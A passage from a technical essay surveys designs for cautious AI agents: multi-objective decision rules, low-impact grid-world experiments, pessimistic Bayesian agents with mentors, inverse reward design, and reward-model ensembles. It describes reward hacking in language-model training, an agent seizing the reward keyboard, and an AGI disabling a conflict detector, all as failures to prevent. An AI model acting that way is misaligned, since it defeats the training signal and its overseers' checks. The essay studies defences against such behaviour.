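| Rule | Choice from all six | Choice from Wait, A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | A | A |
| Sum or mean | A | A |
| LELA | A | A |
| SFELLA | E | A |
| ELA or MORE | E | C |
| Maximin | E | Wait or C (tie) |
| Non-negativity, then sum | B | C |
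| Safety threshold of zero, then task | D | C |

Under SFELLA, the gain needed to offset a loss grows much faster than the loss itself. A loss of one point can be offset by a gain of about 4.6 points on one other objective, but a loss of two points needs a gain of about 594, and a loss of three needs nearly 200 million. The rule therefore works much like a veto on large losses but allows small ones in exchange for a larger gain. In the trolley problem, an agent using SFELLA does not divert the trolley at (4, −1), where the score is −0.11, but does at (4,000,000, −1). People who would make the same two choices may find SFELLA closer to their own view than a veto.

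ELA never diverts the trolley, however many lives are at stake, because saving them adds at most 1 to the score and the act itself subtracts 1.72. With three objectives, gains on two of them add less than 2 to the score, so a loss of ln 3 (about 1.1 points) or more on the third always scores below waiting. With n objectives the limit is ln n, so ELA is in effect a veto that tolerates slightly larger losses as objectives are added.

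These results depend on the units. Near zero, SFELLA's curve is almost straight, so small losses count about as much as small gains. If the designer divides every figure by ten, SFELLA scores A at 0.77, B at 0.43 and E at 0.37, and the robot mops. Smith and colleagues included a scaling factor for each objective in their formulas but left it at 1 in their experiments. They designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in their test worlds went well beyond that range.

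### Low-impact agents in four grid worlds

The test worlds came from earlier work on side effects. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gave agents one reward for their task and another for leaving their surroundings undisturbed. A program computes the second reward directly from observations of the world, so nobody has to list the possible kinds of damage.

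The measure is *potential-based*: each state s has a number Φ(s), and the reward for a step from s to s′ is the change Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is minus the number of bottles on the floor, the reward is −1 for dropping a bottle and +1 for picking it up again. The rewards for a whole episode add up to the difference in Φ between the last state and the first, so an agent that cleans up after itself gets a total reward of zero. The agent can also work out its total so far from the current state, without having to remember it.

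Each world also has a performance score that the agents never receive, which includes the damage the designer really cares about:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five squares. It earns 25 for each bottle it delivers and loses 1 for each step. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square in between. A broken bottle costs 50 on the hidden score.
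- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps and push it somewhere from which it can be moved back. The hidden score falls by 25 for each wall the box ends up touching.
- In Doors, the agent can walk around in ten moves, go through two doors and leave them open in six, or close them behind it in eight. An open door costs 10 on the hidden score.

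Vamplew, Foale and colleagues compared a single-reward agent with agents that chose actions by several versions of lexicographic ordering. Agents that used thresholds could stall during training. In BreakableBottles, an agent that has picked up two bottles can't put one down, and every step towards the destination risks a breakage. If the agent estimates that this risk takes the impact objective below its threshold, it avoids any action that would finish the task. As training goes on and the agent explores less, it stops getting into this position.

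The researchers also found that noisy value estimates interfere with non-linear rules. A small error in an estimate changes a sum only slightly, but it can push a value across a threshold and change the agent's choice.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a stalled agent should ask a person if the cautious rule rejects the action that a plain sum would choose and leaves no other usable plan. When the robot's only options are Wait and D, D scores higher under the sum and Wait scores higher under SFELLA, so the robot would ask. When E is also available, the robot could do E without asking anyone.

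### Smooth curves against thresholds

Smith and colleagues trained agents in the four worlds for 5,000 episodes, then ran them for another 100 without further learning, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each setting. The table gives the average hidden score.

| World | Sum, in training | Threshold, in training | SFELLA, in training | Sum, afterwards | Threshold, afterwards | SFELLA, afterwards |
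|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

In BreakableBottles, the SFELLA agent ended up performing no better than the threshold agent but made fewer serious mistakes while learning. In some runs, the threshold agent's task performance stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around episode 4,000. The threshold agent gives its task little weight while its impact estimates are below the threshold, whereas SFELLA always gives the task some weight. SFELLA's advantage during learning would benefit an agent that has to learn in a real kitchen rather than a simulator.

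The result was reversed in Sokoban, where SFELLA mostly failed to learn the safe route and scored only 4.36 after training, against the threshold agent's 40. ELA beat SFELLA in Sokoban during training (5.28), but did much worse than SFELLA in Doors (−9.33) and UnbreakableBottles (16.35).

A fifth rule, squared error based alignment (SEBA), did no better than the sum. It leaves the task value unchanged and replaces the alignment value x with −x², which makes sense only if x is never positive. But the potential-based reward is positive whenever the agent undoes some damage, so SEBA would penalize picking up a bottle as much as dropping one.

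Smith and colleagues predicted that smooth curves would work better than a threshold if the scale of the alignment reward changed. They multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and trained the agents again. When they rescaled the alignment reward, SFELLA did significantly better than the threshold agent during training in six of the 16 cases according to their table (five according to their text) and worse in two. When they rescaled the task reward, it did better in ten cases and worse in five. They concluded that the evidence for their prediction was mixed at best.

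The failure in Sokoban was largely due to the scale of the alignment reward. With that reward multiplied by 10, SFELLA reached 40 after training, the same as the threshold agent. But the same change lowered SFELLA's training score in BreakableBottles from 6.54 to 4.44, and multiplying the reward by 100 lowered it to −3.49.

The rescaled results for the plain sum deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments for non-linear rules. With the alignment reward multiplied by 100, the sum scored 36.00, 43.62, 43.00 and 40.00 after training, in the order of the table, all within 0.01 of the threshold agent's scores at the original scale. The sum's averages during training (6.05, 27.42, 3.95 and 10.86) were all higher than the threshold agent's. A single weight therefore worked in all four worlds, although it needed tuning, and a factor of 10 was too small for Sokoban. The threshold agent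 had an advantage in the original comparison because its designers had tuned its threshold to these worlds.

These worlds show that a badly scaled sum causes damage, but they don't show that the agent needs a curve or a threshold. Showing that would require either a desirable policy that no weighted sum can reach, like the low-resolution camera setting, or rewards whose sizes the designer can't know in advance.

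Smith and colleagues also investigated why SFELLA had learned quickly in BreakableBottles. They rounded one objective's values to the nearest multiple of a step size before applying the curve, which makes the rule insensitive to small changes, as a threshold does. With alignment steps of 0.01, 1 and 100, the average training score was 6.61, 4.08 and 1.39. With task steps of 100, which is more than the agent can earn in an episode, the score was −40.38. This supports their view that an agent learns faster when the rule responds to every improvement. In UnbreakableBottles, however, coarser alignment steps raised the score slightly, from 27.94 to 28.77.

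### Food, drink and gold

Smith and colleagues also used a task from Rolf that has no end and no single goal, in which an agent moves among three squares. On the food square it gains 0.1 food and loses 0.09 drink per step. On the drink square it gains 0.02 drink and loses 0.018 food, and on the middle square it loses 0.001 of each. An agent that adds up its rewards gets 0.01 per step on the food square and 0.002 on the drink square, so it has no reason to leave the food and lets its drink run down. The MORE and SFELLA agents moved back and forth between food and drink.

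Smith and colleagues then added a gold square, which an agent gives up food and drink to visit, and repeatedly doubled its reward from 0.1 to 1.6 per step. At 0.1, each agent spent about four of the last 5,000 steps on it. At 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent 258 steps there and the MORE agent 40, or about 413 gold against 64. SFELLA ended up with slightly less food and drink.

Going from 3 gold to 4 adds only 0.03 to the score under MORE, but 0.22 under SFELLA. The MORE agent visited the gold most often when it was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 per step. At higher values it made fewer visits, because a few were enough to give it nearly all the gold it could value. This indifference to large gains is useful if the gold stands for money and the food for somebody's safety, but harmful if the gold stands for a cure for a disease.

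### Faults in threshold Q-learning

Under a threshold rule, the best next action can depend on past reward, so the standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer applies. Suppose the robot must get as much task value as it can and end with total safety of at least zero. Mopping the hall is worth (10, −3) on task and safety. Afterwards the robot can dry the floor for (1, 3) or load the dishwasher for (3, 0). Mopping and then drying totals (11, 0), which meets the threshold.

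Tercan and Prabhu describe two versions of threshold Q-learning, and neither finds this plan. A version by Gábor and colleagues caps the stored values at the threshold, so drying is worth 0 for safety instead of 3, and mopping is worth −3. A version by Li and Czarnecki stores the full values and applies the threshold only when the agent chooses. Once the floor is wet, drying and loading the dishwasher both meet the safety threshold if only later rewards count, so the robot loads the dishwasher for its higher task value, and mopping is again worth −3. If the state included the robot's running total, it would show that the robot had three points to make up.

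Tercan and Prabhu found that threshold Q-learning also fails on a common type of control problem, in which the most important objective is to reach a goal and the others measure the quality of the route. They propose adjusting the policy directly, without learning the best values first. At each step, their algorithm takes the most important objective that is still below its threshold and finds a small change to the policy that would raise it. It then adjusts the direction of that change until it is close enough to the directions that favour the more important objectives. The designer sets how close it must be, which determines how strictly the agent protects what it has already achieved. The algorithm did well on the cases where threshold Q-learning had failed, though Tercan and Prabhu claim only that it has the potential to solve the wider problem.

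They also point out a link with constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one objective while keeping others above set levels. If all the thresholds can be met together, their order makes no difference, and a method for constrained problems is enough. Otherwise, the designer can add the constraints one at a time, in order of importance, until they can no longer all be met.

Skalse and another group of colleagues developed lexicographic algorithms that do converge, but these algorithms solve a narrower problem. One type learns values and allows only a very small slack, the amount by which an important objective may fall short of its best possible level. The other adjusts the policy and turns the priorities into penalties with adjustable weights. As Tercan and Prabhu note, both assume a strict order and can't treat everything above a threshold as equally good. A robot that puts safety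 first in this sense always picks D from the six options, so a family that wants the house to be safe enough, and then clean, needs the threshold.

### Ties and inflated estimates

Non-linear rules can also mislead an agent in a world without randomness. Suppose a door leads to a room where the robot must do one of two jobs, worth (6, −2) and (−2, 6). Maximin scores both at −2, so the robot picks one at random each time. Its estimate for going through the door settles near their average, (2, 2), and it therefore prefers the door to a sure (1, 1), even though either job scores only −2.

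Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call this *value function interference* in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their example, the average scores lower than the two tied outcomes, so the agent avoids its best action. They ran 100 trials for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. For many combinations, nearly all the agents that broke ties at random settled on the inferior policy. With curves that magnify losses, the average scores higher than the outcomes, so the agent is less cautious than its designer intended.

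If the agent always breaks ties the same way, the estimate describes a possible future. Consistent tie-breaking reduced the share of trials that ended with a wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points, but some agents still failed because their preferred action kept changing as they learned. Making one of the tied outcomes worse by 0.0001 led almost all agents to the best policy. A more thorough remedy is to learn the distribution of outcomes, not only their average, and apply the rule to each outcome. The agent could also learn from a single reward that already includes the rule, but it would then lose the separate values.

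The same paper tests what happens when an agent's estimates are too high, a known tendency of Q-learning with neural networks. Vamplew and colleagues took ten policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure, added an error to the policies' true values and recorded which policy each rule selected. They recorded 1,000 choices for each combination of rule and error size, drawing the weights or thresholds at random.

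When every value was too high by the same amount, the sum made no mistakes. The threshold rule made many mistakes even with tiny errors, and as the errors grew, almost all its choices were wrong. In one case, the threshold for time was −13, and a policy with a treasure of 18.5 just missed it by taking 14 time steps. An error of 2.5 lifted the policy's time value over the threshold and moved the policy from eighth place to first. A rule that scores options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point made more mistakes than the sum but fewer than the threshold rule.

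Measuring every option relative to waiting protects the household robot against such shared errors, but not against errors that differ between options. With those, the sum sometimes chose wrongly too, but it was still much more reliable than the threshold rule. The test didn't include SFELLA. SFELLA's curve has no jump at zero, but it is very steep for large losses. If the robot overrates D's privacy value by 0.1, D's score rises by about 14. That doesn't matter while safer options are available, but small errors could decide the choice in an emergency where every option involves a large loss.

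### From tables to neural networks

In nearly all these experiments, the agents store their estimates in tables and their worlds are tiny. The Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public implementation of the two bottle worlds, has five locations, three actions and at most 360 states. At this size, researchers can work out the right policy by hand, repeat an experiment hundreds of times and trace a failure to its cause. One clear failure shows that a rule is not safe in general, and a larger world may contain the same situation many times.

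The successes are harder to generalise. The agents had only two or three objectives, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a smooth rule would avoid paralysis with twenty. In the four impact worlds, only the agent moves anything. These worlds therefore don't test whether a measure that compares the world with its starting state would lead the agent to interfere with other people, as the agent that took the sushi off the conveyor belt did.

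Learning with neural networks adds errors that a table doesn't have. Li and Czarnecki applied threshold Q-learning with a neural network to city driving. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Li and Czarnecki found that capping the stored values introduces a bias that is especially harmful when a network estimates them. They replaced the fixed thresholds with slack. Interference may also get worse. Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence that the preferred action changes extremely often while deep value-learning agents train, and each change mixes different futures into the estimates for earlier states.

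## Caution that comes from uncertainty about a single goal

The rules so far make an agent cautious by protecting each of its goals against the others. An agent with only one goal can also have reason to be cautious, because it may not know what the goal requires. Smith sketched such an agent in his comment on Byrnes's essay. It is Bayesian, meaning it assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. It combines its theories of what counts as utility into one probability distribution over each action's utility, and takes an action only if that utility can't fall below zero.

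Smith noticed that there may always be a remote chance of a loss, in which case the rule would prevent the agent from acting. He suggested making the agent loss-averse instead. A designer could also limit the chance of a loss to, for example, 5%.

### Three guesses about one goal

The six-option table can describe this agent with the same figures. Suppose the family wants one thing from the robot, and the robot has three theories about what it is: finished housework, fewer hazards or more privacy. Mopping (A), at (10, −1, 2), is worth 10 if the first theory is right, −1 if the second is and 2 if the third is. A robot that rejects every option with a negative figure uses the same formula as before, which requires the lowest figure in the row to be at least zero, so it again permits Wait, B, C and E. But a robot with three objectives expects all three figures to be correct, while this robot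 expects only one to be, as in Bewley's theory.

The difference matters once the robot learns more. Suppose the three theories start out equally likely, and the robot sees a parent mop the floor and leave it wet. The robot assigns this behavior a probability of 0.2 if the family's goal is to remove hazards and 0.8 otherwise. The probability of the hazard theory falls from 33% to 11% after one observation and to 3% after two. A robot that tolerates a 5% chance of a loss may then mop. If evidence ruled out the hazard theory altogether, the safety column would disappear, and A, now (10, 2), would pass even the strict rule.

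Evidence can't eliminate a goal that the robot really has. It might raise the −1 in the safety column to 0, but the column would remain and could rule out the next dangerous action.

### The worst case over possible worlds

A robot may also be unsure how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this situation. The agent has a large collection of world-models and assigns each one a probability. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, between 0 and 1. The agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a level β, then picks the policy whose lowest expected value across those models is highest.

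Suppose the household robot assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8% to three models of the kitchen floor and spreads the remaining 2% over others. A new cleaning fluid is worth 0.9 under the first model, 0.8 under the second, and only 0.1 under the third, where it ruins the floor. Water is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With β at 0.85, the robot considers only the first two models and uses the fluid. With β at 0.95, it considers all three and uses water.

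Such an agent avoids trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose its action. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

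Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model. The proof uses a doctored model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is the doctored model's initial probability divided by w. As long as E hasn't happened, both models fit the evidence equally well, so no observation can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the doctored model stays in the set that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

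The designer doesn't have to describe E or know that it is bad. But if w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be above 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control can make w much larger. They also assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, that the true reward never drops below some positive minimum, and that a program can check for E within set limits on time and memory. In general, the agent would need far too much computation to build. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the robot will take to match its mentor.

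The guarantee covers every unprecedented event that meets these conditions, including welcome ones. It doesn't cover harm with a precedent, so if the mentor has already left the floor wet, the guarantee no longer applies to the robot doing so. The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time, whatever β is.

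Since world-models also predict rewards, the agent can be pessimistic about what its reward means. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who types the reward on a keyboard. Under one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, so seizing the keyboard yields a high reward. Under another, it reflects how satisfied the operators are, so seizing the keyboard yields a low one. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, but a sufficiently pessimistic one expects little reward from doing so. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as informal motivation.

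### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply the same caution directly to the reward in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer writes a reward function with particular training situations in mind, and that it probably leads to good behaviour there. The robot infers which true rewards would make the designer's choice sensible. It gives a candidate reward a higher probability if the behaviour produced by the designer's function would score well under that candidate in the training world. This probability is adjusted for how well the behaviour produced by other reward functions would have scored.

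"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. The training world contains no lava, so the designer forgets to penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design recognises that any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the reward gives it no information about lava. It samples candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava.

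In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test worlds, and the cautious robot entered it less often than the literal one, even without a lava detector and with only 50 numerical features for each square. The task became much harder for both robots when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

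The robot can look for the worst case once for the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one red and one blue square of unknown terrain. One candidate reward gives them −5 and +5, and the other gives them +5 and −5. The whole route is worth 0 under both candidates, but taking the worst case at each step gives −10, a total that neither candidate gives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found the stepwise version substantially more reliable. They suspect this is because different sampled rewards can capture the worst case for different types of terrain, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that captures it for every type at once.

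Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for measuring reward. If the robot measures each option's reward relative to that of one particular option, it will pick that option unless another is better under every candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's initial state, its average experience in training, and a measure of the total reward available. Average training experience worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test worlds. They acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold, and think it should ask the designer instead.

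### Ensembles of reward models

Developers use a similar method on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If it optimises the scores too hard, it exploits the reward model's errors and its responses get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation or reward hacking.

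Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models on the same data from different random starting points and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

The five networks that estimated the safety of mopping returned scores of −1, 0, −3, 1 and −2. The mean score is −1 and the lowest is −3. The variance is 2, so the third rule gives −2 when λ is 0.5.

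Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality. In some runs they reversed a quarter of its preferences to imitate disagreement among people. They first had a language model write up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles of five reward models improved the final quality over single models by up to about 30% without the reversed preferences and 70 to 75% with them. Overoptimisation did not appear with the two cautious rules, but it did with the mean when preferences were reversed.

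When the language model was trained on the scores, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated the rest. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tests how often this fails, using 25 reward models for each task and model size, trained from five separately pretrained networks. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those with shared pretraining, and both beat single models. But all the members shared some errors. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.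 Taking the lowest score also worked less well than the other rules tested, which included the mean and the median.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified a zero-point problem. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt doesn't change its predictions. Suppose one model scores responses X and Y at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. If each response is judged by its lowest score, X and Y tie. If the second model adds 5 to both its scores, X wins, and if it subtracts 5, Y wins. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models to keep the scores for each pair centred near zero. Subtracting each model's own score for a fixed reference response would also remove the constant, much as the household robot subtracts its forecast for waiting.

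### Where the method stands in 2026

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may make low rewards more probable but pays a cost for departing from the agent's beliefs. The resulting score is

S = −c × ln(average of exp(−r/c))

where r ranges over the possible rewards and c sets the adversary's cost. As c grows, S approaches the mean, and as c shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. For the five safety estimates, S is −1.10 at c = 10, −1.84 at c = 1 and −2.84 at c = 0.1. The variance rule matches the formula exactly if the rewards follow a bell curve and λ is 1/(2c). Otherwise it can be far too pessimistic. At c = 0.1 it gives −11, well below the lowest of the five estimates.

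With c = 1, the formula ranks value vectors exactly as MORE and ELA do, because taking an average and a logarithm doesn't change the order of the sums. A curve designed to balance several objectives therefore also gives a rule for choosing actions when the agent is uncertain about a single reward.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula is only as good as its estimate of uncertainty. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that an error shared by every network in an ensemble cannot be detected from the scores alone. If all five networks rate a response two points too high, their scores are the same as if they had correctly rated a response that was two points better. Developers therefore need an outside check, such as an answer key.

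Adding more networks doesn't solve this. If m networks have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) networks with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, five networks are only as accurate as 1.67 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above two.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in training. A language model learned from several evaluators' judgements how to solve school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising. The same thing had happened with one evaluator.

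Other researchers have extended the approach. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a training method that needs no separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps a single reward model and subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar responses. Ensembles can also use less compute than they did in 2023. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the reward models one shared network with separate final layers, and reports that this worked as well as a full ensemble in initial experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues traced errors to shared pretraining, so reward models that also share a network may have more errors in common.

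*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse when a model later trains on its own responses.

### Taking the lower of two critics

Many reinforcement-learning agents also take the lower of two estimates, but they do it to correct a bias toward overestimation. They train two value networks, or *critics*, on the same reward. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each critic's estimate for each action is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the agent picks the action the first critic rates highest, that critic's estimate for it is almost certainly +1. An agent that learns from this estimate will overestimate the value of earlier states too.

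The second critic is equally likely to rate the chosen action at +1 or −1, so the lower of the two estimates is also equally likely to be +1 or −1. It averages 0, which is correct. The agent needs no zero point or default action for this, because it is trying to forecast accurately. It may still take a large risk if the forecast is favourable.

### Does caution require several objectives?

These designs show that an agent with one goal can refuse risky actions and ask for help. They also have two advantages over a veto on listed objectives. The lava robot avoids something its designer forgot, whereas a veto can't protect the child's castle if the castle isn't on the list. And an agent that is cautious because it is uncertain can become less cautious as it learns, so it needn't refuse the same harmless action forever.

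However, this protection ends once the robot is certain of the goal. If it learns that the family's one goal is the sum of the three columns, it knows that mopping is worth 11, and it mops. Supporters of a single goal can reply that if the family objects, the sum was never its goal, and the true utility function should include a penalty for any loss of safety. That is correct, but the robot then refuses to trade safety for clean floors because of its utility function, not because of uncertainty.

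The robot can also become sure of something false. Cohen and Hutter assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work well unless the hypotheses include a reasonable approximation of the truth. Even then, evidence can mislead the robot. If the parent mopped only while the toddler was away, the robot may abandon the hazard theory just before the toddler comes home. A separate safety objective would remain in place after this mistake, although the robot might still misjudge how dangerous the floor is.

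A robot with several objectives can't tell how uncertain it is about any of them if it keeps only one estimate for each. Suppose a new camera app gets a privacy value of 0, so the veto permits it. Five privacy networks might have returned 0, 1, −4, 2 and 1. These values also average 0, but their spread shows that the robot knows little about the app.

A designer could combine the approaches by training five networks for each of the three objectives. Letting any one of the fifteen estimates veto an action would be very strict. If each estimate for a harmless action has an independent 10% chance of coming out negative, the action passes 73% of the time with three estimates but only 21% with fifteen. A more practical design would first combine the five estimates for each objective, with a moderate penalty for disagreement, and then apply the veto to the three results.

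Distinguishing the two kinds of conflict would also help the robot ask better questions. If its safety networks give different estimates of the wet floor's danger, it needs to find out how slippery the floor is. If they all predict that mopping makes the house less safe, the family has to decide whether clean floors are worth the added risk.

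## Several values in the brain and in brain-like designs

Byrnes based his 2020 proposal for cautious agents on a theory of how people evaluate plans. In 2021 he proposed separate value functions for separate kinds of reward. He believed then that the brain doesn't have them, but a few months later he concluded that it does. Recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, give some support to this conclusion. Bursts of dopamine appear to signal the prediction errors that drive TD learning.

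### From familiar parts to a decision

In the 2020 account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds the world-model and assembles plans from pieces of that model. The frontal part of the cortex handles plans and actions. The basal ganglia store a reward prediction for each pattern of activity there and update these predictions by TD learning. They also combine the predictions for a plan's pieces into one number, and the higher that number is, the more they strengthen the plan.

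Suppose the household robot works this way and considers option D, going through every room while sending video to an outside server. The table splits the plan's value by part and by kind of reward. This assumes that the values of the parts sum to the value of the whole plan.

| Part of the plan | Task | Safety | Privacy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking and tidying the rooms | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
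| Sending the video | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Whole plan | 6 | 3 | −5 | 4 |

Byrnes's 2020 agent stores only the totals for the parts, 9 and −5. An agent with a value function for each objective has the values in the bottom row, 6, 3 and −5. A veto on negative numbers blocks the plan in both cases.

The two vetoes can give different results. If mopping (A) is a single part, a veto over parts permits it because its total is 11, even though it makes the floor less safe. The reverse can happen with clearing the stairs (B). Suppose the robot must first fetch a box from the garage, which loses it one task point, and the clearing itself is worth (5, 1, 0). The whole plan is worth (4, 1, 0), which passes a veto over objectives, but the trip to the garage is worth −1 and fails a veto over parts. TD learning reduces this problem, because a trip that regularly leads to tidy stairs gains some of their value.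 The veto over parts would still block the plan if the trip had usually led to nothing useful.

### Detecting conflict

A veto works without anyone noticing that the agent's values conflict. Byrnes also proposed a detector, a separate program that monitors the agent as it assembles plans and looks up predictions. If a plan combines a very high prediction with a very low one, the agent pauses so that engineers can examine both sides. A plan whose parts all look bad doesn't trigger the detector, since the agent isn't motivated to carry it out.

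Byrnes distinguished conflict from confusion, which concerns beliefs. An agent is confused when two parts of its world-model that have both predicted well in the past now make opposite predictions. He thought a program could detect confusion too, but he was less sure how it should respond, because the cause might be something harmless, like a misunderstanding about proteins. He suggested pausing the agent only if the confusion involved something critical to safety, such as its idea of its own programming or of its supervisor's corrections.

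He gives the example of an AGI that considers filling the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He assumes the AGI starts with habits and values that work well together in ordinary life, much like those of a helpful person. Some of them would presumably favour the hedonium plan and others would count strongly against it, so the detector could catch the conflict and stop a plan that no engineer had thought to forbid. This works only if at least one stored prediction is strongly negative, and the AGI may never have learned from experience to expect low reward from any part of the plan.

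Byrnes's worry about thresholds applies to the detector as well as the veto. A detector that flags any option with one part above 5 and another below −3 catches option D, but it misses D if the upper threshold is raised to 10. He also worried that the mechanism might not match what people mean by an inner conflict. A robot that has learned to avoid stairs and to value tidy bedrooms would report a conflict every evening, but people wouldn't call that a dilemma.

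An AGI that understood its own design might also try to disable the detector, so Byrnes wanted it to like having one. He imagined engineers finding the concept of the detector in the AGI's world-model and keeping the reward prediction for that concept positive, but he had no method for doing this. He added that every safety feature of a self-aware AGI has the same problem.

### Can the parts of a plan disagree for long?

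In his appendix, Byrnes speculated that the brain may not allow such a conflict within a single thought. Nobody can imagine a rock that is both falling and stationary, because the two ideas make incompatible predictions. He guessed that the brain treats high and low reward predictions as incompatible in the same way, so that holding an idea with a high prediction and one with a low prediction in mind together pulls the two predictions closer. He suggested that if you picture Hitler being kind to his dog, you may think slightly better of Hitler or slightly worse of dog lovers.

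A veto over parts could wear off as the robot keeps thinking about a plan. Suppose that each time it thinks about option D, the predictions for the option's two parts, which start at 9 and −5, move a fifth of the way towards their average of 2. After three rounds they are about 5.6 and −1.6, and after six they are about 3.8 and 0.2. The veto then no longer applies, though the robot has learned nothing new about the outside server.

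Byrnes at first thought it absurd to build an AGI this way, because a plan can have both good and bad aspects. But he then reasoned that predictions of the same reward should agree.

He also described why the conflict might persist. In his view, the brain's rewards depend on what a person is thinking about as well as on what happens. Someone who has diverted the trolley can feel good when thinking about the lives saved and bad when thinking about the person killed, and each thought correctly predicts its own reward. Byrnes believed that when he considered the trolley problem, he switched between the two thoughts and never held both at once. A detector for such a mind would have to compare successive thoughts about the same plan, because no single thought would contain the conflict.

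### Dividing reward by kind

In his 2021 essay on multi-dimensional rewards, he divides the reward itself. He begins by asking why agents normally use a single number. An agent needs one to compare the plans it has thought of and to learn which plans are worth thinking of, since there are far too many to compare them all.

His design still uses a single number for both purposes but calculates it later. To compare plans, the agent adds up its value outputs, one for each reward component. To learn which plans to consider, it adds up the prediction errors and uses the total as an ordinary agent would.

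Byrnes estimated that twenty value outputs would add only a few percent to the whole system's computation, because the final connections to the outputs are a small part of a typical neural network. The network might also learn more accurately, since its designers have already split the reward into components. If the system separately learned which plans to consider for each component, it would need several times as much computation, and he saw no obvious way to combine the results.

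The design that needs less computation leaves the agent with old habits when its rewards change. Byrnes imagined a person whose brain suddenly stops rewarding the respect of people they admire. Under his scheme, that person would still think of telling a joke, but the idea would no longer appeal to them, and they would tell the joke only occasionally, out of habit. He thought this was safe enough because an AGI would be dangerous mainly when it devised clever new plans, and it would almost certainly evaluate those before acting.

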